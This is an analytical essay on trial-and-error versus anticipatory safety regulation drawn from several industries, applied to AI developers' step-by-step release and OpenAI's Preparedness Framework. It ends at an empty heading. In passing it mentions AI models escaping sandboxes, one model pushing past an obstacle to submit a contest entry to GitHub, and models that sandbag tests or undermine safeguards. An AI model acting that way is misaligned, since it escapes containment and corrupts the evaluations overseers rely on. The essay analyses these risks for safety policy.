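The case they admired most was gene splicing (recombinant DNA research), in which scientists insert genetic material from one organism into another. In the mid-1970s many people feared that an altered microbe would escape and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) banned six classes of experiment and graded all the others by risk. Researchers had to use sealed facilities and microbes that were unlikely to establish themselves outside a laboratory, so an escape would probably have done no harm. Scientists then tested the worst cases they could think of, starting with the strain of bacteria that most laboratories used. The tests were reassuring, and thousands of ordinary experiments caused no known illness. The NIH gradually loosened the rules until it had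 dropped all the bans and most of the containment requirements.

Morone and Woodhouse generalized this into a procedure. Regulators begin with protections strict enough for the worst plausible case. They prioritize testing and monitoring so that they learn about the most important uncertainties first. Then they tighten or relax the protections, depending on whether the danger looks worse or milder than they feared. Woodhouse called this approach "sophisticated trial and error". Unlike in Lindblom's version, officials plan for errors beforehand so that the errors will be small.

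Nuclear power began in much the same way. Early regulators expected accidents and relied on a strong containment building to keep the radiation in. But the rules for reactors became tighter while those for gene splicing became looser, which Morone and Woodhouse attribute to differences between the technologies. By the mid-1960s reactors had become so large that nobody could guarantee the building would hold, so regulators had to concentrate on preventing the core from melting. Reactors were also harder to test. Engineers could melt one on purpose in a remote place, but that would show them only one of the many courses a meltdown can take.

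The change to prevention also left regulators less prepared for a meltdown, which supports Wildavsky. Because the core was never supposed to melt, researchers stopped studying what would happen if it did. Twenty years later, regulators still did not know how much radioactive material would escape, or whether a molten core would cause a steam explosion powerful enough to break the building open.

La Porte and Consolini thought that even sophisticated trial and error was not enough for some functions. This method lets errors happen behind a barrier, such as a sealed laboratory, that separates them from the people they might hurt. An air traffic controller handling a full sector has no equivalent.

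Morone and Woodhouse had already replied to an earlier version of La Porte's argument that air traffic control is a special case, because controllers have nearly complete information and can go wrong in only a few ways. With a new and complex technology, they argued, nobody knows enough about the possible errors to prevent them all, so people who aim to avoid all errors will fail. Both sides seem to be right about the activities they studied, since La Porte and Consolini's cases were mature technologies and Morone and Woodhouse were describing how a government should introduce a new one.

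The remaining case is a technology that is new, so its errors are unavoidable, and that nobody can contain. Morone and Woodhouse gave two examples, ozone depletion and global warming, and were much less optimistic about these than about gene splicing. AI developers who restrict a new model at first and widen access as evidence comes in are roughly following the gene-splicing procedure. One difference is that the biologists deliberately chose weak microbes for their experiments, whereas a developer usually wants each new model to be more capable than the last.

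### Errors that people find too late to fix

Even a modest error can be permanent if people discover it after they have come to depend on the technology that caused it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, examined this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs, laws and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. He recommended that people who must choose without this knowledge prefer options that will stay easy to correct.

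Global warming is an example. When Morone and Woodhouse were writing, scientists disagreed about whether doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise the average temperature by 1.5 or 4.5 degrees Celsius, and several years of intensive research had hardly narrowed the range. An American scientific committee recommended more monitoring and no immediate cuts in emissions, while the world was building more coal-fired power stations. But a 1985 study suggested that most of the warming from gases already in the air had not happened yet, so a government that waited for clear evidence would by then be committed to a good deal more warming.

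*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, treats the dilemma as a tension between knowing enough about a risk to choose a response and having enough control to carry it out. The tension is more severe for some issues than others. For instance, governments have tended to do better where people understand how a technology causes harm, even if the technology is new.

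The dilemma is milder for software that a company runs on its own computers, although the company cannot change the arrangements customers have made around the software as easily as the software itself.

### Analysing hazards before the crash

Aircraft designers in the first half of the twentieth century learned largely by a method engineers later nicknamed "fly-fix-fly". They built an aircraft, flew it, investigated any crash, and changed the design. Many pilots died this way, but the method worked because each crash destroyed only one aircraft and usually left wreckage that investigators could examine.

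Trial and error suited long-range missiles badly. A missile of the 1950s carried a nuclear warhead and a great deal of explosive propellant, and it had no pilot who could notice a fault and land. Engineers on the US missile programmes began to list the hazards in a design, work out how each could arise, and change the design before anyone built it. They called this system safety, and the US Department of Defense issued a general standard for it in 1969.

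Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised fault tree analysis in the early 1960s while studying the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. For example, a tank might overflow only if a valve sticks and the alarm also fails. If the valve sticks on one filling in 1,000 and the alarm independently fails one time in 100, the tank will overflow on one filling in 100,000. The analyst adds up the probabilities of all such combinations to get the probability of the accident. This works even if no tank has ever overflowed, because the figures for valves and alarms come from ordinary use. This kind of anticipation therefore depends on trial and error with the parts, whose failures are common and survivable.

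Nuclear engineers adopted the method, and Morone and Woodhouse list its weaknesses. An analyst may overlook a sequence. Parts that seem independent may share a weakness. For example, one power cut could disable both the valve and the alarm. Operator mistakes and terrorism are also very difficult to quantify.

The answer is also hard to check from experience. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed, as an aiming point, that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. For a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, Morone and Woodhouse calculate that this allows at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills one person. As with the Vinson's landings, n trials without an accident rule out only risks above about 3/n, so 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without such an accident to confirm that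 they met the goal.

### Where the five conditions come from

Morone and Woodhouse conclude that trial and error works well if the effects of errors are bearable and intelligible feedback arrives fairly soon after a decision. Most of the five conditions for safe iteration are versions of these two requirements.

One condition for safe trial and error is that harm is bounded, so that people can bear the errors. Wildavsky and Weiner set the same limit when they single out difficulties from which people could not recover. La Porte and Consolini also ask whether people can bear the consequences of an error.

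Their feedback requirement has two conditions. Somebody has to find a failure quickly, and investigators have to be able to trace it to a cause. Either condition can be met without the other. The evidence against DDT was eventually clear but slow to accumulate. Crime figures arrive promptly, but when a police force puts more officers on the subway and crime falls, the cause may be the officers, the economy or the weather. Morone and Woodhouse point out that a force that credits the wrong cause may copy its tactics elsewhere and be surprised when they fail.

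In their opening chapter, they discuss reversibility, using the examples of polluted groundwater that takes centuries to recover and the extinction of a species on which others feed. They leave it out of their final two requirements, perhaps because they regard permanent harms as just less bearable. Reversibility should be a separate requirement because permanent harms add up. If a factory spills a little solvent into the groundwater every month, each spill is bearable, but after thirty years the town has no drinking water. Collingridge adds that a harm can become irreversible while people are still trying to find out whether it exists.

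The condition that lessons carry over to the next system goes beyond what these writers proposed. Morone and Woodhouse come close to it when they say that if Americans had merely reacted to each danger separately, with no carryover of learning from one type of risk to another, there would be little assurance of averting the next danger. Wildavsky assumes carryover when he says that later generations of a machine are safer. That assumption is reasonable for steam engines and reactors, which engineers change slowly, but less so for products that differ from their predecessors in ways their makers do not fully understand.

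Morone and Woodhouse advise creating the conditions for safe trial and error where they are missing. If errors could be severe, people should contain them first. If the cause of a result would be hard to identify, they can run a pilot programme that holds other influences steady. If feedback would come too late, they can try several approaches at once, as the builders of the first atomic bomb did when they did not know which way of enriching uranium would work. These remedies can conflict, because simultaneous trials bring the answer sooner but also expose people to several dangers at once.

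The conditions can each be met to different degrees, and strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. Slow feedback about pesticides was tolerable because most of the harm was local and moderate. Quick detection can also limit harm, as when someone stops a leak early. But good feedback is useless after an error that ends the activity, so bounded harm is the most important condition.

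### The arithmetic of ruin

If each trial of an activity has an independent 1 per cent chance of ruin, meaning a loss that ends the activity for good, the chance of surviving 50 trials is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. Ruin within 69 trials is slightly more likely than not, and the chance of surviving 500 is less than 1 per cent.

A good average return does not change this. Suppose each trial has a 1 per cent chance of wiping out a company's capital and otherwise adds 10 per cent to it. Average capital then grows by 8.9 per cent per trial, because 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.089, and after 50 trials it is 1.089⁵⁰, or about 71 times the original sum. But out of a thousand companies, about 605 have 117 times what they started with and about 395 have nothing. After 500 trials the average is more than a billion billion times the original sum, but only about seven of the thousand companies are still in business.

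The average outcome across the thousand companies matters to an investor who owns a small share of each, but it is nearly irrelevant to someone whose whole livelihood depends on one company and who cannot share in the others' gains.

When losses are bounded, it is legitimate to judge trials by their average result. Suppose each successful trial earns £10 and each failure, again with a probability of 1 per cent, costs £100. The average gain is £8.90 a trial, or £445 over 50 trials. About 39 per cent of people will have at least one failure, the same share as were ruined before, but somebody who fails only once still finishes £390 ahead. Ending up with a loss takes at least five failures, which has a probability of about one in 7,000. As people make more trials, their own average gain tends to get closer to £8.90, whereas under a risk of ruin, more trials make ruin more likely.

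Even a £100 loss is ruinous for somebody who has only £80 at the first failure, because they cannot keep trying. Wildavsky's claim that richer is safer is right in this respect, since larger reserves make some ruinous errors survivable.

The same arithmetic answers one of Wildavsky's objections to caution. In 1979 he argued that anyone who assesses a risk has already weighed how bad each outcome is by how likely it is, so adding "let's be conservative" counts the danger twice. This holds if people will face many similar risks and can recover from each. But if one outcome would end all later trials, weighing it as a single bad result leaves out everything people would have gained from those trials. Schulman makes a related point about the operators of hazardous systems. A probability describes how often something happens over the long run, so two "hundred-year" floods in successive years might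 be mere bad luck. An estimate that allows for an event in any given year is little comfort to operators who must prevent it every year.

Wildavsky also made the strong point that refusing to act carries risks. If a disease has a 1 per cent chance each year of destroying a society, and a trial of a drug that could stop it carries the same chance, refusing the trial makes the society no safer. The arithmetic applies to both choices, so it favours caution only where waiting is safer than trying.

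He also preferred many small trials by different people to a single central plan. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of his book in *Reason* magazine, describes large numbers of people exploring the unknown, some of whom are harmed while society learns from what happened to them. This works if only the person who took the risk is ruined. Of the thousand companies above, 395 fail, and the others can study their mistakes. But if one company's failure would ruin all of them, as some writers fear an uncontrolled AI system would, spreading the trials among many companies gives no protection. Fifty companies making one such trial each impose the same 39 per cent chance of ruin on everyone as one company making fifty.

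Perhaps his best reply is that people learn, so the risk need not stay at 1 per cent. If they halved it after each trial, to 0.5 per cent, then 0.25, and so on, the chance of surviving 50 trials would be about 98 per cent, and further trials would barely reduce it. But they would have to learn about the ruinous failure from trials in which it did not occur, so their only evidence would be smaller failures and near misses, which they would have to interpret correctly.

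## Statistical studies and experiments on learning from failures and near misses

An organization that must avoid its worst possible failure has to learn from smaller ones, from near misses and from failures elsewhere. Management researchers have tried to measure how well organizations do this, mostly using long accident records. Others have run experiments on how people interpret near misses. All of these studies cover activities other than AI development, such as rocket launches, air travel and surgery, where people usually agree on what counts as a failure and hear about it quickly.

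### Rocket launches

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, studied attempts to put spacecraft into orbit between 1957 and 2004. Launches suit this research because failures are hard to hide. For each launch, they estimated how the chance of failure was related to the organization's numbers of past successes and failures. Organizations with more past failures were less likely to fail again. They learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of the failure also mattered. According to a University of Colorado Denver press release, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), organizations that fail spectacularly often flourish more in the long run.

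The paper opens with the launch of the space shuttle Columbia in January 2003. Three months earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank of another shuttle, Atlantis, and struck one of its boosters. Atlantis completed its mission and NASA kept flying. When foam hit Columbia's wing, the damage caused the shuttle to break up on its return, killing all seven people aboard. NASA made major changes only after these deaths. It grounded the shuttles for two and a half years, and investigators made 29 recommendations.

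If large failures teach the most, an organization that prevents all of them also gives up its best lessons, a drawback that defenders of anticipation rarely consider. But Madsen and Desai could only observe learning in organizations that launched again. A lost rocket is expensive, and sometimes people die, but the organization usually survives. Their results describe learning from large survivable failures, and would be the same whether or not an unsurvivable failure was possible.

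### Finding learning in random numbers

The usual method of measuring learning from failure, which estimates the chance of failure from the numbers of past successes and past failures, can show apparent learning where there is none. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested it on 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failure regardless of what had happened before. Each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is three times the whole risk. They repeated the test on 1,000 random data sets, and most of the results were statistically significant.

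To see why, suppose somebody rolls a die many times and counts each six as a failure. If the rolls are grouped by how many sixes came before them, every group except perhaps the last ends with a six, and all its other rolls are successes. Each failure therefore comes when the number of past successes is at its highest for that group, so past successes seem to make failure more likely. Because the die's real risk never changes, the calculation has to offset this by making past sixes seem to reduce the risk. Bennett and Snyder also found that the standard significance test does not work on a running total of successes or failures, because such a total behaves like a random walk, drifting without returning to any average.

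Bennett and Snyder then examined liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011, counting a transplant as a failure if the patient died within a day. The usual calculation suggested that hospitals learned from these deaths, but it produced an effect about twice as large from random data. They therefore tried a method without these faults, which looks only at the most recent operations. After such a death, the next patient at the same hospital was 0.74 percentage points more likely to die within a day. The average risk was a little over 1 per cent, and the estimate of the increase is imprecise. Deaths earlier in the previous ten transplants made no clear difference.

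Bennett and Snyder do not claim that organizations fail to learn, and they note that each earlier study differs somewhat from the version they tested and that extra controls may reduce the bias. Their method detects quick learning well, but a hospital that spends a year rewriting a procedure after a death would show no improvement in its next ten operations. They also compared hospitals within the same year, which hides any lesson that all hospitals learned together. Still, Madsen and Desai's counts of past successes and failures are the kind of data Bennett and Snyder warn about, so the launch results are weaker evidence than they appear.

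### Small failures at airlines

Airlines have many more small failures than large ones to learn from. US regulators record an accident when someone dies or is seriously hurt, or when an aircraft is substantially damaged. They record an incident when something less serious affects or could affect safety. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, report that the nine largest US airlines had about six serious incidents for every accident between 1986 and 1996. The industry has also become much safer. American Airlines, for example, had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s and 3.8 in the early 1980s.

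To find out how much of this improvement came from an airline's own errors, Haunschild and Sullivan collected the 1,346 accidents and incidents of 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997. They used each airline's record over the previous three years, giving more weight to recent events, to estimate its accident and incident rate in the following year. The average rate was about four per 100,000 departures. Each additional past event was associated with a rate only about 1 per cent lower.

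The variety of causes mattered much more. Haunschild and Sullivan sorted causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error and poor maintenance, and calculated an index of variety, −Σ P ln P, where P is the share of causes in each category. An accident with one cause scores 0. One with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. Airlines whose individual accidents and incidents had more varied causes did better later. An increase in variety of one standard deviation, a typical difference between airlines, was associated with a rate about 22 per cent below the average. When they measured variety across all of an airline's events, the reduction was about 41 per cent, and the number of past events no longer had a detectable effect. But airlines with more events also tend to have more varied ones, so the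 effects of number and variety are hard to separate.

An airline executive described how variety among accidents can help a company learn from them. His airline had two accidents in one year. In one, a pilot took off without having the aircraft de-iced. In the other, mechanics forgot to put some covers back after repairing an engine, and both engines lost oil in flight. Each accident had an obvious culprit, and the airline might have dealt with them separately. Because they were so different, it looked for what they had in common and found that everyone was under pressure to depart on time. If pilots had forgotten the ice both times, the airline would probably have responded with more de-icing training.

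Haunschild and Sullivan found that this benefit went mainly to specialist airlines, which flew few types of aircraft. They suggest that complex organizations already have so much varied information that they use additional complexity less well.

Their results also complicate the idea that large failures teach the most. Airlines with more severe past events had higher rates afterwards, by about 2.2 per 100,000 departures for each step on a four-point scale. A badly run airline will probably have both worse accidents and more of them, so this does not prove that severe accidents teach nothing. Haunschild and Sullivan included severity only to separate its effect from that of variety.

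Bennett and Snyder list this study among those that used the suspect method. Their criticism applies less to it than to the launch study, because it counts only the last three years, which is close to the remedy they recommend, and because its main finding concerns variety. When Haunschild and Sullivan analysed incidents alone, airlines with a wider variety of them later had fewer incidents, but those airlines may not have become less likely to crash. Amalberti argued that the rare accidents of a very safe industry may have different causes from its everyday lapses.

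### Other people's failures

Organizations can learn from failures at other organizations without suffering the same failures themselves. In Haunschild and Sullivan's study, airlines with varied fleets seemed to learn less from their own record and more from the experience of other airlines and from general improvements in technology. This kind of learning could also answer the objection that anticipation, or preventing failures in advance, deprives organizations of a strong source of lessons, because all the others can learn from one organization's disaster, provided that they survive it.

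Companies do not automatically learn from each other's failures. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995 but Air France had not made them. The two airlines flew the same type of aircraft under strict regulation, so lessons should have passed between them more easily than between most companies.

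Baum and Dahlin's study of American railways suggests one reason. According to *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship*, it found that railways learned mainly from their own accidents when their safety record was close to their target, and turned to other railways' accidents when the record was unsatisfactory. If AI developers behave the same way, a company that is satisfied with its own record will pay the least attention to a competitor's failure. The study is also on Bennett and Snyder's list, so its estimates need the same caution.

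### Learning from one event or none

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) asks how an organization can learn about events it has almost never experienced, and describes two broad strategies. The organization can learn more from a single event by examining many details of it and gathering the different interpretations of the people involved. A company that has merged only once, for example, has also made hundreds of smaller decisions along the way and can study each of them. The organization can also simulate experience by working through events that nearly happened or that it has only imagined.

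They judged these methods by two standards. A method is reliable if it leads people to a shared interpretation of what happened, and valid if that interpretation helps them understand and predict events. A method can be reliable without being valid, since everyone at a company might agree on a wrong explanation of an accident. March and colleagues warned that none of the methods they observed was guaranteed to produce agreement, valid knowledge, better performance or even survival. They offered ideas about learning from fragments of history and did not measure how well the methods worked.

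Aviation has the best-known system for learning from near misses. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, controllers and others can report anything they consider dangerous. The system removes the names of people and airlines, and pilots will not lose their licence for reporting that they possibly broke a rule. Retired pilots and controllers read the reports, look for patterns, and warn the FAA.

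The analysts once noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s while following at the prescribed distance. The reports revealed the danger before anyone had died and showed that the official safety margin was too small, which is what a near-miss system is supposed to do. But the system can only recommend changes, and the information never reached the people at the FAA who could have changed the rule. They did nothing until the turbulence had caused several accidents.

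The national reporting system collects reports from the whole country, so it can detect a pattern in events that each airline would regard as a one-off. But it removes the airlines' names, so nobody can use it to find a problem specific to one airline. American Airlines set up its own confidential scheme with its pilots' association and the FAA, which has fewer reports to compare but can change the airline's procedures. Tamuz also cautions that a rise or fall in the number of voluntary reports is weak evidence of whether flying has become safer.

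In *On the Edge*, a study of nuclear power plants, Marcus and Nichols (1999) argued that organizations neglect the warnings in unusual events partly because their resources are limited and partly because of how they allocate them. For example, a plant that assigns all its staff to running the reactor has nobody left to investigate an unusual valve problem.

### Near misses that reassure people

The obstacle discussed so far is getting the lesson to somebody who can use it. People may also draw the wrong lesson, because a near miss such as the Thule crash can reassure them as easily as warn them.

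Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, suspected that people treat a near miss as a success when chance helps to avert the failure. In one experiment, students and NASA staff rated the performance of a manager who had escaped failure by luck much like that of one who had simply succeeded.

In another, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Everyone received data on how often such conditions led to failure, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group made riskier choices. If the failure data were good, a few near misses should have changed their estimate of the risk only slightly. For example, if rovers had failed in 20 of 100 storms, three more drives without a failure would lower the estimate from 20 per cent to 19.4 per cent.

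*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) extended the earlier work to hurricanes and to oil rigs in the path of a storm. It found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to take precautions. For example, a homeowner whose street stayed dry in the last hurricane may conclude that the house is safe, while a neighbour who noticed that the water stopped just short of the door may leave early.

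These experiments show a tendency in how people judge imagined situations in which they have little to lose. They do not show how often organizations with professional investigators make the same mistake, but NASA made it with Atlantis, and some participants in the 2008 experiments were NASA staff.

This finding is a problem for iterative deployment. A developer that releases a model and sees no disaster has more evidence than before, but people tend to read too much into this kind of evidence. If staff relax their safeguards a little after every uneventful release, they will become less cautious through a process that was meant to make them more careful. The remedy in the later experiments is to ask how close the event came to disaster, which requires somebody to know what a disaster would have looked like.

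Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, explains why this is difficult even for people who reason well. In *Warning, or False Alarm?*, he observes that safety professionals often know roughly how many near misses there are for each accident. Suppose engineers know that one in a hundred overheated tanks explodes. If the number of overheated tanks at their plants rises from two a year to ten, they can expect an explosion about every ten years instead of every fifty, so every near miss is a useful warning.

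But suppose nobody knows how often an overheated tank explodes, and one in two seems as likely as one in a hundred. After five tanks overheat without exploding, the probability that the rate is one in two falls to about 3 per cent, because five escapes in a row would be rare at that rate. It is then reasonable for people to worry less about each overheated tank, even as they learn that tanks overheat more often than they thought.

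AI developers are mostly in this position. Nobody knows how many harmless sandbox escapes to expect for each seriously harmful one. Developers also cannot assume the ratio will hold for the next model, because a more capable model can do more once it escapes. Ten harmless escapes by one generation of models would be weak evidence that an escape by the next would also be harmless.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on a different system's good record. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recount that Boeing argued to regulators that one of the aircraft's subsystems was safe because it had worked well on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues use this and other disasters to argue that organizations fail to act on many hazards that are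 well known beforehand. They recommend that AI developers examine themselves critically after near misses and give more weight to habitual sceptics. Their argument is based on the history of other industries, and they present no data on whether AI developers already do this or whether it helps.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, apply a similar idea to the people who use AI systems. They suggest that repeated satisfactory experiences can make people's reliance on a system grow faster than its reliability justifies, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. The gap between reliance and reliability would then become visible only when a failure has serious consequences. They offer this as a perspective, and their graph of the widening gap illustrates the idea without using measured data.

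## Why AI developers say they release models step by step

OpenAI has argued for years, in several public documents, that people will learn to handle AI safely by using it every day. Kasneci and Kasneci fear that everyday use will lead people to trust AI systems more than they should. Other developers have published plans for severe risks. These documents are good evidence of the reasons the companies give, but weak evidence that releasing models step by step works, and a company that earns money from its releases would have a motive to release models even if it learned nothing from them.

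### OpenAI's argument

The argument for gradual release starts with the limits of testing. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI wrote that despite extensive research and testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it also wrote that most expert predictions about the field had been wrong so far, which made it hard to plan without experience. OpenAI describes AGI, or artificial general intelligence, in that document as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.

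OpenAI repeated the point in May 2024, after both leaders of its long-term risk team resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI and that empirical understanding could help, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

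Morone and Woodhouse thought the same about new technologies in general, so this premise is fairly well supported. But it does not by itself favour release. If nobody can list the ways people will use a model, nobody can be sure that all the results will be survivable, and that could equally be a reason to keep the model in the laboratory.

OpenAI also argues that society needs time to adapt. In its 2023 essay, the company wrote that a gradual transition lets people experience AI's benefits and drawbacks firsthand, governments write rules and the economy adjust, "while the stakes are relatively low". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) summed up the strategy as getting AI into many people's hands so that they could get used to it and expose its flaws quickly.

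Releasing models step by step gives the public practice that it would miss if a company built its strongest version in secret. People can learn things that no developer could learn for them, such as how schools should treat homework written by a chatbot. How much time they have to learn depends mostly on how fast models improve, and releases can speed that up by bringing in money and provoking competitors. In 2023, OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the costs that might one day outweigh the benefits of deployment.

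The case for releasing models step by step depends most on the premise that progress is continuous. OpenAI used to imagine AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) instead describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

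OpenAI accepts that its reasoning would be different if progress came in a jump. In that case "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", and developers would have to treat today's systems with much more caution than their abilities seem to justify. OpenAI thinks people in the field disagreed about the release of its chatbot, ChatGPT, because those who expected a jump thought it harmed safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

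OpenAI shares the Berkeley researchers' worry about a trial that nobody can repeat. In 2023 it explained that it deployed weaker versions of the technology to avoid situations in which there is "one shot to get it right". La Porte and Consolini's operators try to prevent the first serious error in such situations, while OpenAI hopes to have practised enough beforehand that little will be new. An aircraft carrier's crew also builds up practice during a workup, handling a few aircraft before it handles many. But the crew knows from the start what a full deck looks like, whereas OpenAI is practising for a system that nobody has built.

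"Continuous" also covers two claims: that abilities grow in small steps, and that the lessons of one model hold for the next. The first can be true when the second is false. The OpenAI model that submitted its contest entry to GitHub may have been only a little more persistent than its predecessors, which had given up at the same obstacle. Anyone who had watched those earlier models would have concluded that the sandbox was good enough.

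Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports a related objection from Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Trager said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from earlier ones.

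In 2023 OpenAI expected that even if the transition began slowly, it would go quickly in its final stages, because AI might speed up its own development. Even continuous progress could be too fast for anyone to study one system properly before the next arrives. People dispute whether progress is continuous enough for OpenAI's argument to hold, especially those who think the decisive failure can happen only once.

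### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI's 2025 account uses GPT-2, a language model the company announced in February 2019, as its example of the older approach. GPT-2 could write poetry and a few coherent paragraphs, but longer passages often drifted into nonsense. OpenAI published only a small version at first, gave some news outlets limited access to a demonstration, and released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. Many academic researchers thought OpenAI's fears of misuse were overblown. Some suspected a publicity stunt, and one AI publication wrote an open letter urging the company to release the model.

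In 2025 OpenAI attributed its caution about the release to the discontinuous view, in which developers treat present systems "with outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, who had taken part in the discussions about the release, accused OpenAI in March 2025 of rewriting history. According to Nolan, he said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Many security experts had thanked the company for its caution at the time. Brundage also said that none of this caution had depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a jump.

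The order of events supports Brundage. OpenAI published increasingly large versions over nine months and reported what it learned, which is iterative deployment on any ordinary definition. Its motives are harder to establish, because the evidence is the recollections of people who now disagree, and OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

Brundage was more worried about future models. He thought that under the post's burden of proof, people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to act on a concern, and the company would otherwise keep releasing models. Wildavsky wanted much the same rule when he asked advocates of a precaution to show that the danger was real.

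The history of GPT-2 cannot show that this rule is right. If an immediate full release had carried a one in ten chance of serious misuse, most likely nothing much would have happened, and the people who wanted to wait would have looked foolish. OpenAI also could not recall the weights after publishing them, so it had to take any precautions beforehand.

Other critics Nolan interviewed attacked step-by-step release itself. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, called the 2025 post an excuse to release products without first making sure they were safe. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI risk, said gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful abilities before developers had fully dealt with them. He called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could get away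 with it. The history of pesticides shows that other industries have, although regulators now ask much more of pesticide makers. Chaudhry is right about exposure, and OpenAI's argument depends on it, because the public has to encounter a flaw to discover it.

### Harms that developers plan to prevent

OpenAI never proposed to learn everything by releasing models step by step. In 2023 it wrote that it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. By 2025 it was describing measures it might take in that case, such as testing a model only in secure settings or giving access only to trusted users. It relies mainly on its Preparedness Framework to decide which dangers call for such measures.

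In the April 2025 version of that framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The threshold is deliberately high, and OpenAI says its other safeguards also address lesser harms. A collision between two airliners, which air traffic controllers treat as something that must never happen, would normally fall below this threshold.

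The framework gives close attention only to abilities that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the ability to a severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it immediately or would have no practical way to remedy it. In 2025 the abilities that met these criteria concerned biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

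Two of the criteria closely match the conditions for safe iteration. OpenAI does not regard a severe harm as bounded, and an irremediable harm is not reversible. For such harms, the company accepts the case for anticipating them. It says in a footnote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks may call for significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

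OpenAI handles persuasion differently. It used to track the risk of models manipulating people's opinions, but removed this from the framework in 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. The company now relies on rules for users, training its models to follow those rules, and investigating misuse, including covert influence campaigns. This is mostly trial and error, because investigators can only find a campaign after it has begun. That may be reasonable for a single campaign, which people can expose and answer. But if many campaigns slowly changed what a country's voters believed, the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, even if it was never sudden.

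OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model can also reach Critical by speeding up AI development, for example if it produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

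A developer with thresholds has to name a danger, measure how close a model is to it and choose safeguards before anyone is harmed. If it followed only trial and error, it would release the model and then find out what was dangerous about it. A developer with thresholds can still learn from errors below them.

Thresholds are least useful against dangers that nobody has named or can measure. OpenAI lists some of these as research areas, including models that deliberately do badly in tests and models that undermine their own safeguards. Either behavior could make the company's measurements of the abilities it tracks unreliable. OpenAI also treats a single measurement as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people may later find better ways to bring them out.

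Only OpenAI enforces the framework. An internal group of leaders recommends what to do, senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. The company may relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer did and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

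By September 2026, Altman thought that frameworks of this kind had mostly covered the deployment of finished models and that companies now had to focus on developing and evaluating models safely. Rules about release would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI had begun to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, before any reinforcement learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable.

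### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

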